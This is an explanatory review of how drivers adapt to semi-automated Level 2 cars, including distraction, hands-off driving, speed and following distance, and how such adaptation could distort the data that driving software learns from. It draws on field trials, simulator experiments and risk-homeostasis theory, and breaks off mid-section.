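# How drivers adapt to semi-automated cars, and what the cars learn from them

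## What is driver adaptation, and how can it reach a car that learns?

Driver adaptation is the change in how people drive, watch the road and correct their car once the car does part of the driving. It can reduce the safety benefit that engineers hoped for. If the car's software learns from driving data, those data will include the changed behaviour, which can lead the software to drive in ways nobody intended.

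For example, a commuter drives a car that steers, brakes and accelerates by itself on the motorway. In the first weeks she keeps her hands on the wheel, and when the car drifts towards the lorries on a long bend, she steers it back. Each correction is a takeover, which means the driver overrides the automation by steering, braking, accelerating or switching it off. The drift never leads to anything worse and the support is otherwise good, so by the third month she has relaxed and lets small errors pass. The manufacturer's engineers train the next software update on logs from its cars, and they treat any stretch without a takeover as acceptable driving. The drift she no longer corrects is therefore counted as acceptable, and after the update the car drifts a little more on the long bends.

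This example is hypothetical, but there is evidence for its first half. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reviews four-week field trials in which drivers using the automation grew more likely to be distracted as the weeks passed. The second half, in which training on a driver's silence makes the car drive worse, is an argument about what could happen.

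### Cars that drive while a person supervises

The commuter's car is semi-automated, which means it steers, brakes or accelerates by itself for stretches while a human driver remains responsible and must supervise. Engineers and regulators usually place such cars on the six-level scale in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, a global association of engineers. The scale divides driving into steering, controlling speed, and detecting and responding to objects and events. It excludes choosing a destination or a time to leave. The level depends on who does each part and who takes over when the automation cannot continue.

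| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Detecting and responding | Fallback | Conditions of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | One by the system, the other by the driver | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who must be ready to respond | Limited |
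| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The limits in the last column are the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and conditions the makers designed the function for. A level applies to the function in use, not to the car as a whole, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 after the exit. Emergency braking does not raise the level because it acts only for a moment.

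Semi-automated vehicles are those at Levels 1 and 2, and Level 2 matters most here. At Level 2, the system controls both steering and speed, but it can recognise and respond to only some of what happens on the road, so the driver has to handle the rest. According to SAE International, the driver decides when to switch the system on and off, supervises it throughout, corrects it when necessary, and immediately takes over the whole driving task if the situation demands it. The system must disengage as soon as the driver asks. SAE Update's plain-language chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), tells drivers that they are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering".

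These duties describe the design, not what people do. Under the standard, a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver, but a neglectful one. Functions at Levels 3 and 4 should also monitor and enforce their own operational design domain, but Level 2 functions need not. A driver may therefore be able to switch on a Level 2 motorway function in a town, and whether to do so is largely the driver's choice. Nkusi and colleagues put the share of newly registered vehicles with a Level 2 system at about 28% worldwide in 2024. They point out that any safety benefit from those systems depends on drivers who keep monitoring.

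### Behavioural adaptation, misuse and disuse

The idea that drivers respond to a safer car by driving differently is much older than automation. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) quotes a 1938 paper in which Gibson and Crooks wrote that better brakes shorten the stopping distance, but the driver soon learns the new distance and keeps only the same relative margin as before.

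By the 1980s this had become a dispute. The geographer John Adams warned the British parliament that drivers wearing seat belts would take more risks, at the expense of pedestrians and cyclists, and parliament asked for careful studies to accompany the new seat-belt law. Two years later, those studies had not supported his warning. According to Pfafferott, in *Behavioural Adaptation to Vehicle Design*, the dispute led the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, to convene an expert group. The group accepted that drivers compensate, but it chose the word "adaptation" because it is neutral and doesn't imply a theory of why they do so.

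The group's report, the OECD's *Behavioural Adaptations to Changes in the Road Transport System* (1990), supplied the definition that most later work uses. As Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026), in *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, cite it, behavioural adaptation means "behaviours which may occur following the introduction of changes" to the system of roads, vehicles and users, provided that they "were not intended by the initiators of the change". Harm is no part of this. An adaptation can be good, bad or neutral:

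- Drivers whose cars warned them when they left their lane used their turn signals more, according to a study that Melman (2015), in *State Of The Art Measuring and Modelling Techniques to Asses Behavioral Adaptation*, describes.
- Taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front more closely than drivers without them, in another study from the same review.
- Some of the 103 Tesla drivers whose interviews make up *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* changed their choice of route, which in itself is neither safe nor unsafe. Others described less aggressive driving, and others again overreliance and fading skills.

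In practice, many researchers use "adaptation" to mean only harmful changes in behaviour. Melman reports the turn-signal result but excludes it from the definition. The wider definition is more useful for a car that learns, because any change in behaviour, including a welcome one, can alter the data it learns from.

The OECD group also identified conditions that make adaptation likely. Pfafferott lists several of them: the driver can perceive the effect of the new measure, gets direct feedback from it, gains freedom of action and feels safer. A car that holds its lane on the motorway for an hour meets all four, but it gives the driver much less information about its weak spots. Sullivan, Flannagan and colleagues (2016) observe in *Literature Review of Behavioral Adaptations to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* that drivers find it hard to notice and understand limits that a system seldom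 reaches.

Driving researchers have adopted the terms that Parasuraman and Riley introduced for adaptations to automation in *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is relying too much on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. The relaxed commuter is a mild example. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that would help, often because of false alarms.

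Collision warnings give many false alarms when designers forget how rare danger is. Suppose a warning sounds in 99 of every 100 dangerous moments and in one of every 100 safe ones. If one moment in 10,000 is dangerous, the driver hears about 100 false alarms for each true one and may well switch the warning off.

Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for designers and managers automating what they can without regard for human performance, which leaves people with whatever work remains. They thought abuse promotes both misuse and disuse. The driver supervising a Level 2 car is uncomfortably close to their description, because they have to handle whatever the software cannot recognise.

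### How driving software learns

A policy is the rule, usually learned, that the car's software uses to turn what it senses into driving actions. For example, if the lane marking on the right is 40 centimetres too close and there is a left-hand bend ahead, the policy outputs a steering angle and a speed.

A reward function is the numerical score that a learning system is trained to maximise. Engineers might give a point for every second in the lane, and subtract ten for hard braking and a thousand for a collision. Anything they leave out of the score, such as how people feel when the car passes close to a lorry, does not affect the result. This can produce a misaligned policy, which scores well in training but does not meet the needs of drivers and other road users.

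In imitation learning, engineers train a policy to reproduce recorded human driving. At each recorded moment, the training program compares the steering angle the policy would have produced with the one the human chose, and adjusts the policy to reduce the difference. Muzahid, Zhao and Wang (2024), in *Survey on Human-Vehicle Interactions and AI Collaboration for Optimal Decision-Making*, note that behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, lets a car learn an individual's style. They also warn of overfitting, where a policy matches its recordings so closely that it performs poorly in new situations.

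Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. In a simulator, the policy might change lanes early on one run and late on the next. A reward function scores each run, and the policy shifts towards whatever scored better. This method needs no human examples, but somebody has to write the reward function.

A driver can influence what the car learns in two ways. The car can use her steering as an example to copy, and its training score can count her takeovers as penalties, which is one of several ways to train on takeovers.

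### From the driver back to the car

With these terms the motorway case becomes a loop of four steps.

1. The car acts. Its policy holds the lane well almost everywhere and drifts on long bends.
2. The driver adapts. As she comes to expect good driving, her vigilance falls: the probability that she notices and corrects an error that needs correcting.
3. The data change. Say the car drifts 100 times a month and her vigilance drops from 0.8 to 0.2. The log then shows 20 takeovers where it used to show 80, although the software is the same.
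4. Training updates the policy. If the absence of a takeover counts as approval, the drift now looks like a problem that has mostly gone away, and the new policy has less reason to avoid it. The car then acts on the new policy, and the driver adapts to that.

An engineer who sees only the takeover counts cannot tell whether the car has improved or the driver has become less watchful. Disuse also distorts the record. A driver who dislikes the drift may switch the system off before every long bend, so the log contains no automated driving from the places where the policy most needs to improve.

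The loop stops at the second step if the driver stays alert, and at the fourth if the manufacturer freezes the policy or judges the drift from the car's measured position in the lane instead of from the driver's reaction. The loop could also be beneficial if drivers drove more smoothly or considerately with the automation on and the software learned from that.

The speed of the loop also matters. In the fast loop, one car adjusts to one driver, perhaps within a single journey, while the driver is adjusting to the car. An error affects only that car, but no engineer checks the new policy before the car uses it. In the slow loop, engineers use logs from drivers across a fleet to train the next release, which may take months. They have time to test the release, and takeovers by attentive drivers may outweigh the lack of takeovers by relaxed ones. But an error that still gets through reaches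 every car that installs the release, including those of drivers who never relaxed.

### How Melman, Beckers and Abbink framed the problem

Melman, Beckers and Abbink (2020), three researchers at Delft University of Technology, treat the driver's adaptation and the car's learning as one problem in *Mitigating undesirable emergent behavior arising between driver and semi-automated vehicle*. Their short position paper illustrates its argument mostly with earlier work from their own laboratory and presents no new experiment.

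They start from the claim that nobody can predict what a driver and a car will do together by studying either one alone. They call what arises between the two emergent behaviour. Designers choose a reward function before the car is on the road, and even a well-chosen one will not suit all drivers in all conditions. Where it does not, the car annoys its driver or even endangers people, so the industry leaves final responsibility with the driver. But drivers also change, through misuse and disuse of the automation, and an algorithm that learns from its interaction with them is learning from people who no longer behave as its designers expected.

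A car could learn its driver's preferences better, and algorithms can infer them even after the car is in use, as Melman and colleagues grant. One family of methods, inverse reinforcement learning, works backwards from observed driving to the reward function that would explain it. But Melman and colleagues argue that a score for the driver and the car together does not necessarily separate what each contributed. A car that stays in its lane gets the same score whether the software or the driver kept it there.

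Their example is a driver who feels supported and so takes more risks. The car responds with more support and gradually replaces the driver, which could end badly in a dangerous situation outside the operational design domain. They offer this fast loop as a possibility, without measurements. They do not discuss the slow loop through a fleet's logs, which is an extension of their reasoning.

They propose three remedies, meant to work together. The first is to build human behavioural mechanisms into the reward function. In their view, drivers stay within limits they find acceptable rather than seek the best possible path, so a car that scores its driving by how risky it feels to the driver should conflict with drivers less often. This approach addresses misalignment at its source, but it only describes how people drive and does not predict how they will change once the car helps them.

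The second remedy is to model how drivers adapt, because a designer who can foresee an adaptation can sometimes influence it. For example, the Delft group found that drivers sped up when a system helped them steer by applying forces to the wheel. The researchers then weakened the help above the speed limit, and drivers settled at around the limit.

Both remedies rely on simplified models, so Melman and colleagues expect misalignment to become rarer and smaller but not to disappear. For the errors that remain, they propose a third remedy, driver-centred interaction design. They favour haptic shared control as long as drivers are responsible. In this design, driver and automation steer together through forces on the same wheel, and each can sense the other's input. On the long bend, the commuter would feel the drift in her hands as it began and could resist it without switching anything off.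 They call the three remedies together "symbiotic driving" and state that the combination has outperformed partial versions on a test track, but they give neither figures nor a reference for that comparison.

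## How does driving change when people use assistance systems?

The loop that Melman, Beckers and Abbink describe depends on drivers changing as they get used to the car. Some researchers have looked for this change by comparing how the same people drive with the automation on and off. Others compare the first weeks of use with later weeks to see whether the difference grows. Both comparisons matter for a car that learns, but only a growing difference can gradually change what the car records while its software stays the same.

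### Attention to the road and secondary tasks

The best-known evidence that drivers relax over time comes from Massachusetts. For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) had ten volunteers drive a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and keeps a set gap to the vehicle ahead, and Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that also steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged when they handled a phone or other electronics, or took both hands off the wheel. Drivers did these things more often the longer they used Pilot Assist. With adaptive cruise control alone, they were disengaged about as often as in manual driving, or less.

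The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that ran the trial with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), corrected its published results after finding errors in how its analysts had coded the video. According to the correction at the top of IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), the ten drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start, up from the "more than twice" originally reported.

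*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) added two later groups, for a total of 29 drivers. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, and each group drove with a different version. After the June 2017 update, the automatic steering cut out less often, and the July 2018 update introduced more insistent warnings to hold the wheel. The researchers measured the share of time drivers spent on visual-manual activity, which needs the eyes and a hand, such as using a phone or touchscreen, eating or grooming. They analysed only driving on motorway-type roads at speeds above 25 miles per hour.

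| Drivers | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates (10) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| After the first update (10) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| After both updates (9) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

At first, the twenty drivers in the top two rows did less visual-manual activity with Pilot Assist than without it, but by the end they did more. The researchers expressed the change in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Between the two fortnights, the odds of visual-manual activity with Pilot Assist rose by a factor of 4.4 among drivers who had the first update and 3.3 among the original ten. But the 95% confidence interval for the original ten runs from 0.96 to 11.2, which just includes 1, or no change.

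The estimates are this uncertain because people seldom used the system. In the last fortnight of analysed footage, the original ten drivers used Pilot Assist for about one hour in total, and the ten with the first update used it for about 36 minutes. The second group spent 24% of that time, or roughly nine minutes, on activities such as eating and grooming, so a few long episodes of eating could change the result considerably.

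The nine drivers with both updates used Pilot Assist for nearly 26 hours. From the start, they were busy with something else for about a third of that time, twice the share in manual driving, and this barely changed over the month. The newer software may have contributed, but these drivers also drove more than twice as many hours as either other group, and their training had stressed the systems' benefits, while the earlier groups had heard more about the limits. The journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), suggests that people who drive a lot on roads where the system works well may adapt almost at once. If so, comparing one fortnight with the next would miss most of the change.

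Studies of Tesla owners, who already know their cars, also show a quick shift. In *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, 16 owners driving on free-flowing highways looked down or at the centre console more often immediately after they switched on Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* used glances recorded around 290 takeovers in non-critical highway driving. Drivers' glances away from the road lasted longer with Autopilot on. They checked fewer things related to driving, and looked most often and longest at their laps or the console, where 22% of glances exceeded two seconds. Their glances at the road were about as long as in manual driving.

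Owners also report watching the road less consistently when automation is on. In the user survey *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, 79% of respondents said they always watch the road ahead when driving manually, and 62% said they do so during partially automated driving. Only 1% said they never watch it with the automation on.

Other field studies found no such effect. In *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, a project of the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, 120 drivers each borrowed one of ten instrumented vehicles for four weeks. The study found no relation between whether they used the automated features and how much they did besides driving. In *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, drivers used their smartphones more each week, whether or not the automation was on. People may relax in any car as they get to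 know it. The Massachusetts trial cannot exclude this explanation because it had no group that drove the same Volvo for a month without the automation. However, among the drivers in the top two rows, it found larger changes with Pilot Assist than in manual driving.

The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) partly reconciles the conflicting findings. The review, conducted by the National Centre for Social Research, covers 59 studies of Level 2 systems. It concludes that research "consistently" links these systems to more secondary tasks, which slightly overstates the evidence it presents. In a long naturalistic study by Dunn and colleagues, experienced users were nearly twice as likely to take up a secondary task with the system on as in manual driving, while new users tended to do less. Stapel and colleagues, by contrast,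 found that drivers made phone calls equally often in both modes and were slightly less inclined to text with the automation on. A study that combines new and experienced users, or calls and texts, could easily find no overall difference.

### Hands on the wheel

Pilot Assist requires drivers to keep at least one hand on the wheel most of the time. The original ten Volvo drivers had both hands off the wheel for 0.5% of their time with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks and 6.2% in the next two.

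IIHS's corrected announcement puts this change at "17 times", comparing the end of the month with the beginning. The later and fuller analysis by Reagan and colleagues gives a similar figure, 17.4, but that figure compares Pilot Assist with manual driving in the second fortnight. The drivers' odds of letting go of the wheel rose about 9.6 times from their own first fortnight. Both increases are large, but they start from almost nothing, and 6.2% of an hour is less than four minutes.

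The other Volvo drivers did not repeat the pattern. Those with the first update hardly ever let go of the wheel. Those with both updates drove hands-off for 1.5% of the time at first and 2.0% later. They usually let go for about four seconds, whereas the original ten had averaged 11 seconds in their second fortnight. Volvo's representatives thought the shorter spells fitted the updated design, which gave clearer reminders and let drivers steer along with the system without it cutting out. The researchers could not separate the effect of the software from differences between the drivers, but the comparison is a reason not to treat hands-off driving as a fixed human response to automation.

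Cadillac's Super Cruise allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel. It works only on mapped highways, and a camera checks which way the driver's head is turned. In *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer gave 14 drivers a car with this system for a month each and recorded 5,514 miles with it engaged. In the ten seconds before the system switched itself off, drivers had both hands off the wheel 78% of the time. The OECD's definition of behavioural adaptation excludes this because it is intended use, but it may still affect how fast people respond.

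Some hands-off driving also stems from what people believe about the car before they get in. In *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) took 16 drivers onto a public highway near Gothenburg in a car with a real Level 2 system and a simulated Level 3 system operated by a hidden human driver. Each participant used two displays, one of them redesigned to make the driver's responsibilities clearer. Drivers made the same kinds of error with both, including confusion about which mode was active, and the researchers traced many of the errors to preconceptions about what such a car can do. Drivers who misuse the system on the first day because of these preconceptions have not adapted to it, but researchers who don't measure a baseline can mistake this misuse for adaptation.

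### Following distance and speed

In the longest detailed field study of speed and distance, people drove more slowly and stayed farther from the car in front with assistance systems, although drivers who feel protected might be expected to do the reverse. Varotto, Mons and colleagues (2022), in *Do adaptive cruise control and lane keeping systems make the longitudinal vehicle control safer?*, analysed ten Dutch drivers who leased BMWs or Teslas. They drove manually for a month, then used adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as they chose for two more months, and averaged about 12,400 kilometres each.

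The researchers divided steady stretches of motorway driving into ten-second intervals. For intervals in which a driver was within the speed limit, they used logistic regression to find what predicted speeding in the next interval. They did the same for time gaps shorter than one second, where the time gap is how long the car would take to reach the current position of the vehicle in front. The regression gives a coefficient for each factor, and raising *e* to that coefficient gives the factor's effect on the odds with the other factors held constant. For active cruise control, the coefficient for speeding was −0.834, so the odds of starting to speed were *e*^−0.834 ≈ 0.43 times those in manual driving. The odds of moving into a short gap were about 0.43 times those in manual driving for one brand and 0.07 times for the other.

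While cruise control is active, the car maintains the distance and the driver only picks a setting. The drop in short gaps is therefore mostly due to the car, as the difference between the brands suggests. Drivers' own behaviour shows in how they use the system. When they pressed the accelerator to override the cruise control, their odds of speeding were about 13 times those in manual driving, presumably because people press it to go faster. They were also more likely to speed the longer the system had been on during a trip. However, Varotto and colleagues found no significant change in speeding from week to week, so there was no sign that driving gradually became riskier.

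The earlier road studies they review mostly agree. In several, drivers kept longer gaps on average with adaptive cruise control, although in one the median gap was shorter. Mean speed, compliance with speed limits and maximum braking did not change in the studies that examined them. In a Swedish-led test of a prototype with 12 drivers, average speed and distance stayed the same. An observer recorded gaps under one second only a seventh as often, but also more sudden braking and more conflicts with other vehicles.

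### Reaction to hazards

Looking away or letting go of the wheel matters for safety if it makes drivers slower or less likely to respond. In the Super Cruise study, Gershon and colleagues measured response times on real roads, analysing 187 occasions when the system stopped steering and prompted the driver to resume. Drivers with both hands off the wheel took 2.4 seconds on average to begin steering, compared with 1.8 seconds for those with at least one hand on it. At 110 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 18 metres in the extra 0.6 seconds.

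In the five seconds after the system switched off, the share of drivers' glances at the road fell from 83% to 68%, while the share at the instrument panel rose from 8% to 27%. The drivers were probably trying to find out what the car was doing, just when they most needed to see the road.

These drivers were responding to an alarm. The commuter whose car drifts on a bend gets none and has to notice the error herself. Evidence on such silent failures comes mainly from simulators, where researchers can stage hazards safely. The Department for Transport reviews one experiment in which drivers had to tell whether stopped vehicles were hazardous. As the drive went on, they got worse at this with Level 2 automation and raised more false alarms, whereas false alarms became rarer in manual driving. In another experiment, drivers anticipated fewer hazards with the automation on. Reagan and colleagues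 cite a study by Schwarz and colleagues in which people took up secondary tasks and then failed to recover from an unexpected failure, even though they had been told to watch for one.

Some of the evidence is more reassuring. Several on-road experiments measured brain activity or reaction times and found new users about as engaged as in manual driving. Most of the reviewed studies of mental workload found little or no difference between assisted and manual driving. These results do not contradict the glance studies, because a driver can be mentally busy and still look in the wrong place.

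Field studies can hardly settle what happens in real emergencies, because they record too few of them. Varotto and colleagues found hard braking in 12 of 7,175 intervals and dangerously short times to collision in 8 of 5,946, so they could not test statistically whether the automation made a difference.

### Better understanding with practice

With longer use, people become careless, but they also learn how the system works. *Long-term behavioural adaptation and learning curve of humans interacting with AVs* (Mbelekani and Yang, 2023) reviews studies in which drivers learned quickly. In a month-long trial, most drivers reported feeling comfortable with adaptive cruise control after about two weeks or 2,800 kilometres. In another, drivers used the system ten times over two months, and their understanding and trust had settled by the fifth use. This fits the power law of practice, under which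 each doubling of practice brings a similar proportional improvement, so drivers learn far more from early trips than from late ones.

Drivers can also learn to trust a system less. The Department for Transport describes a study by Walker and colleagues in which people who drove a Level 2 car on real roads became less confident that it could cope with rain, darkness or a deer in the road. They had not met all of these situations, but had evidently gained a more realistic idea of the car's abilities. In other studies, trust usually grew with use, sometimes more than was justified by the system's abilities.

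On ordinary trips, drivers learn how to switch the system on and what it does on a normal day, but much less about its rare failures. Owners of Level 2 cars did no better than non-owners in two tests of what the systems can do. In a survey of over 700 people, only 9% knew that Autopilot could not reliably detect pedestrians at night.

### Loss of skill and habits that outlast the automation

There is almost no direct evidence on whether drivers who seldom steer forget how, though many people worry about it. The Tesla drivers who reported fading skills were describing their own impressions, and the Department for Transport lists skill fading among the questions that still need long-term studies. To answer this question, researchers would have to test people's manual driving before they got the automation and again months or years later, and compare them with similar people who never had it.

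There is some evidence that drivers briefly have less control of the car when they take over from automatic steering. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an experiment by Navarro and colleagues on avoiding obstacles. Drivers who had been letting the car steer swerved further from their path when they took over, and came closer in time to a collision, than drivers who had been steering all along. When people steer, their gaze continuously guides their hands. Automatic steering interrupts that link, which may take a moment to restore. The result does not imply that the drivers had become worse at driving in general.

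Evidence is mixed on whether habits formed with the automation on persist when it is off. In an early study that Varotto and colleagues cite, the share of cases with a gap under one second rose from 32% in the ten seconds before drivers switched off adaptive cruise control to 65% in the ten seconds after. This could be a habit carried over from the automation, but drivers often switch it off because traffic is closing up or they want to change lanes, which would shorten the gap anyway. In their own data, Varotto and colleagues found no sign that habits carried over lastingly. After they accounted for whether the systems were on, neither speeding nor short gaps differed significantly between the manual month and the two months when drivers had access to the systems.

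For distraction, the Massachusetts trial provides weak evidence in the other direction. The odds of visual-manual activity in manual driving rose between fortnights by a factor of 1.4 among the original ten drivers and 1.5 among those with both updates, but did not rise among those with the first update only. Drivers may have carried a habit formed with Pilot Assist into manual driving, or they may have grown comfortable in a borrowed car. If habits do spread, they would change both the record of takeovers and the recordings of manual driving that engineers use as examples for cars to learn from.

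### Why studies disagree

Drivers choose when to use the automation, and this alone can make it seem to change their behaviour when it doesn't. Suppose people handle their phones 20% of the time on an empty motorway and 5% of the time in dense traffic, whether or not the automation is on, and spend equal time in both. If they switch the automation on for 80% of the empty stretches and 20% of the dense ones, a researcher will record phone use 17% of the time with automation and 8% without. The automation appears to double phone use, although it has no effect on it. Researchers can adjust for traffic if they measure it. They can also assign the mode themselves, but then they no longer observe when drivers choose to use the automation.

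Who keeps using the system can also affect the results. In the Massachusetts trial, drivers used the automation less in the second fortnight than in the first. Reagan and colleagues note that some people tried it cautiously and then gave it up. If those were the most careful drivers, the remaining users would look more distracted on average, even if no individual had changed. The statistical model accounted for repeated observations of the same person, but with so few hours of use it could not fully remove this problem.

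The effect on attention also varies by system. Reagan and colleagues saw modest changes with cruise control alone, which fits two early simulator studies they cite, in which automatic steering weakened attention more than adaptive cruise control did. In *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, some Tesla users described growing complacent with Autopilot, and one described driving 44 miles without looking up. The interviewers found no such evidence for FSD Beta, Tesla's test version of a more ambitious system, perhaps because it made enough visible mistakes to keep people watching.

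Results also vary with the setting and the measure. All the studies in the UK review that found no difference in mental workload took place on real roads, where a lapse can have serious consequences, while half of those that found lower workload used simulators. In a study by Stapel and colleagues, experienced users felt that the automation made driving easier, but an objective test indicated that their mental load had gone up.

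### How much the evidence can bear

The review for the Department for Transport covered 59 studies, selected from 6,210 search results. Of these, 30 used real driving, 21 used simulators and eight were surveys. Only five followed people in everyday driving over extended periods, and only one came from the UK. Samples in the real-road studies ranged from 10 to 132 people, often students or employees of car companies. Many studies consisted of a single drive with a researcher in the car. Apparently none reported calculating how many participants it needed to detect an effect, so a null result may only mean that the sample was too small.

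Interviews fill some of these gaps. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026) interviewed 60 Australian drivers, who could describe things that no camera would capture, such as why they had begun to leave more to the car. But interviews cannot establish how common or how large a change is, and drivers may not notice their own lapses. Drivers also cannot know how they would have driven in the same months without the system.

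The best-supported change is that drivers of Level 2 cars look away from the road for longer and hold the wheel less while the car steers. Studies have found this in several countries and makes of car, though with exceptions. There is also fairly strong evidence that cars using adaptive cruise control spend less time very close to the vehicle ahead, but this doesn't show that the human is driving more carefully. Some evidence suggests that inattention grows over weeks, but it comes largely from small trials of people new to the systems, and some drivers are distracted from the start or never change. Simulator studies provide good evidence that drivers react more slowly to errors the system doesn't warn them about, but the evidence from real roads is much weaker. It is not yet known whether drivers suffer a lasting loss of skill or whether these changes carry over into manual driving.

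These studies recorded drivers' eyes, hands and secondary tasks, which probably affect vigilance, but none measured vigilance itself. A driver who glances at a phone on an empty, straight road may still catch the car drifting on the next bend. To measure vigilance, researchers would need to log every error the car makes, including those that no driver corrected, and follow the same drivers for months.

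## Why do drivers adapt, and what are they trying to hold steady?

When a car steers itself, some drivers look at their phones and others speed up. Both groups may be using some of the car's help for something other than safety. Many traffic psychologists explain this with a homeostasis theory, in which drivers adjust their behaviour to keep some quantity they feel, such as risk or difficulty, near a preferred level. If the car lowers that quantity, drivers do something that raises it again. An engineer who knew which quantity it was could predict how people would respond to a new system before anyone bought it.

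Researchers have mostly looked for this quantity in drivers' choice of speed, which is easier to measure than their attention.

### Steering help and speed

Most early experiments on haptic steering guidance, in which a motor gently turns the steering wheel towards the right path, fixed the speed of the car. Drivers kept to their lane better, but they could not use the help to go faster. One study that let drivers choose their speed compared two groups of 12 people and found no significant difference in speed, but people's speeds vary so much that a study this small could easily miss a real difference.

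In *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017) therefore had the same 24 people drive a simulator with and without guidance, at whatever speed they liked. The road was a single lane with no other traffic, 13.9 kilometres long and 2.2 metres wide, with cones along both edges. The car was 1.8 metres wide, which left 20 centimetres on each side. A red dot appeared on the screen whenever the car hit a cone. They asked people to drive as they normally would and to hit as few cones as possible, but gave no advice about speed.

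Everyone drove in four conditions, in varying order:

- **No guidance.** The driver steered alone.
- **Continuous guidance.** The software predicted the car's position and direction 0.7 seconds ahead and turned the wheel to reduce the error.
- **Fading guidance.** This was the same system up to 125 km/h, but the help weakened above that speed and was gone at 130 km/h.
- **Lane-edge guidance.** The wheel moved only when the software predicted that the car would be more than 20 centimetres from the middle of the lane, and the help stopped once the prediction was back within 10 centimetres.

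For continuous guidance, the torque on the wheel was

T = K × (P × y + D × h)

where y is the predicted sideways error, h is the predicted error in direction, and K, P and D are constants that set the strength of the response. Fading guidance multiplied T by a factor that depended on the speed v in km/h:

- 1 if v is below 125
- (130 − v) / 5 if v is between 125 and 130
- 0 if v is above 130

At 127 km/h, for example, the driver felt 60% of the normal torque.

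| | No guidance | Continuous | Fading | Lane-edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean speed (km/h) | 105.7 | 113.3 | 106.4 | 108.3 |
| Time above 125 km/h | 9.8% | 23.8% | 5.3% | 13.4% |
| Time outside the lane | 7.2% | 3.4% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| Self-rated workload (0–100) | 47.8 | 32.8 | 33.3 | 42.2 |
| Median time-to-line-crossing (s) | 1.32 | 1.89 | 2.09 | 1.36 |

People drove 7.6 km/h faster with continuous guidance than without it, and spent more than twice as much time above 125 km/h. Even so, they left the lane less often and found the task easier. They also had more room for error, measured by time-to-line-crossing, which is how long the car would take to leave the lane if the driver held the wheel still and kept the same speed.

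Melman and colleagues treat this as a safety problem because the extra margin lasts only while the guidance works. If a sensor fails or the system meets something it cannot handle, a faster driver has less time to respond and crashes harder. The road in their experiment ended in a sharp bend that the car could take at about 125 km/h at most. Lane-keeping there did not differ significantly between conditions, but the two largest errors, 1.4 and 0.6 metres, came from drivers with continuous guidance who had entered the bend at 135 and 117 km/h.

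The result for fading guidance is the most informative. Drivers stayed below 125 km/h for 95% of the time, and 14 of the 24 never exceeded it, so for nearly the whole drive they had the same help as with continuous guidance. Yet they drove about 7 km/h slower than with continuous guidance. They seem to have driven slower because they expected to lose the help if they sped up. The researchers had explained each system beforehand and had made everyone exceed 130 km/h in a practice run to feel the guidance disappear. A less interesting explanation is that some drivers took this as a hint about how fast they were supposed to drive.

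The evidence that lane-edge guidance prevents speeding is weaker. Speeds with it did not differ significantly from speeds with either no guidance or continuous guidance. The system also applied no torque 84% of the time, so people were mostly driving unaided. They did not rate their workload significantly lower than without guidance.

Each participant spent only about 13 minutes in each condition, and many came from a technical university. The experiment shows that drivers can speed up within minutes of getting steering help, but it was too short to measure how much faster they would drive after a year.

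### Risk, difficulty or margin

Three theories offer an explanation for the extra speed, and each rests on a well-known experiment.

The psychologist Gerald Wilde thought that drivers hold risk steady. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), he argued that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk it is willing to accept. According to the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia (2011), that level depends on what people see as the benefits and disadvantages of safe and unsafe behaviour. A courier paid by the parcel would accept more risk than a pensioner out for a drive. On this theory, continuous guidance made the narrow lane feel safer, and people sped up until it felt as risky as before.

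Wilde drew on an experiment from the early 1960s, in which D. H. Taylor had 12 people each drive 100 kilometres on roads near London. Electrodes measured how well their skin conducted electricity, which changes with tension. Average skin conductance on a stretch of road was almost uncorrelated with average speed there (−0.04). People were about as tense on a fast country road as in a slow, crowded shopping street, where far more accidents happened per kilometre. Taylor concluded that drivers choose their speed to keep apparent risk constant.

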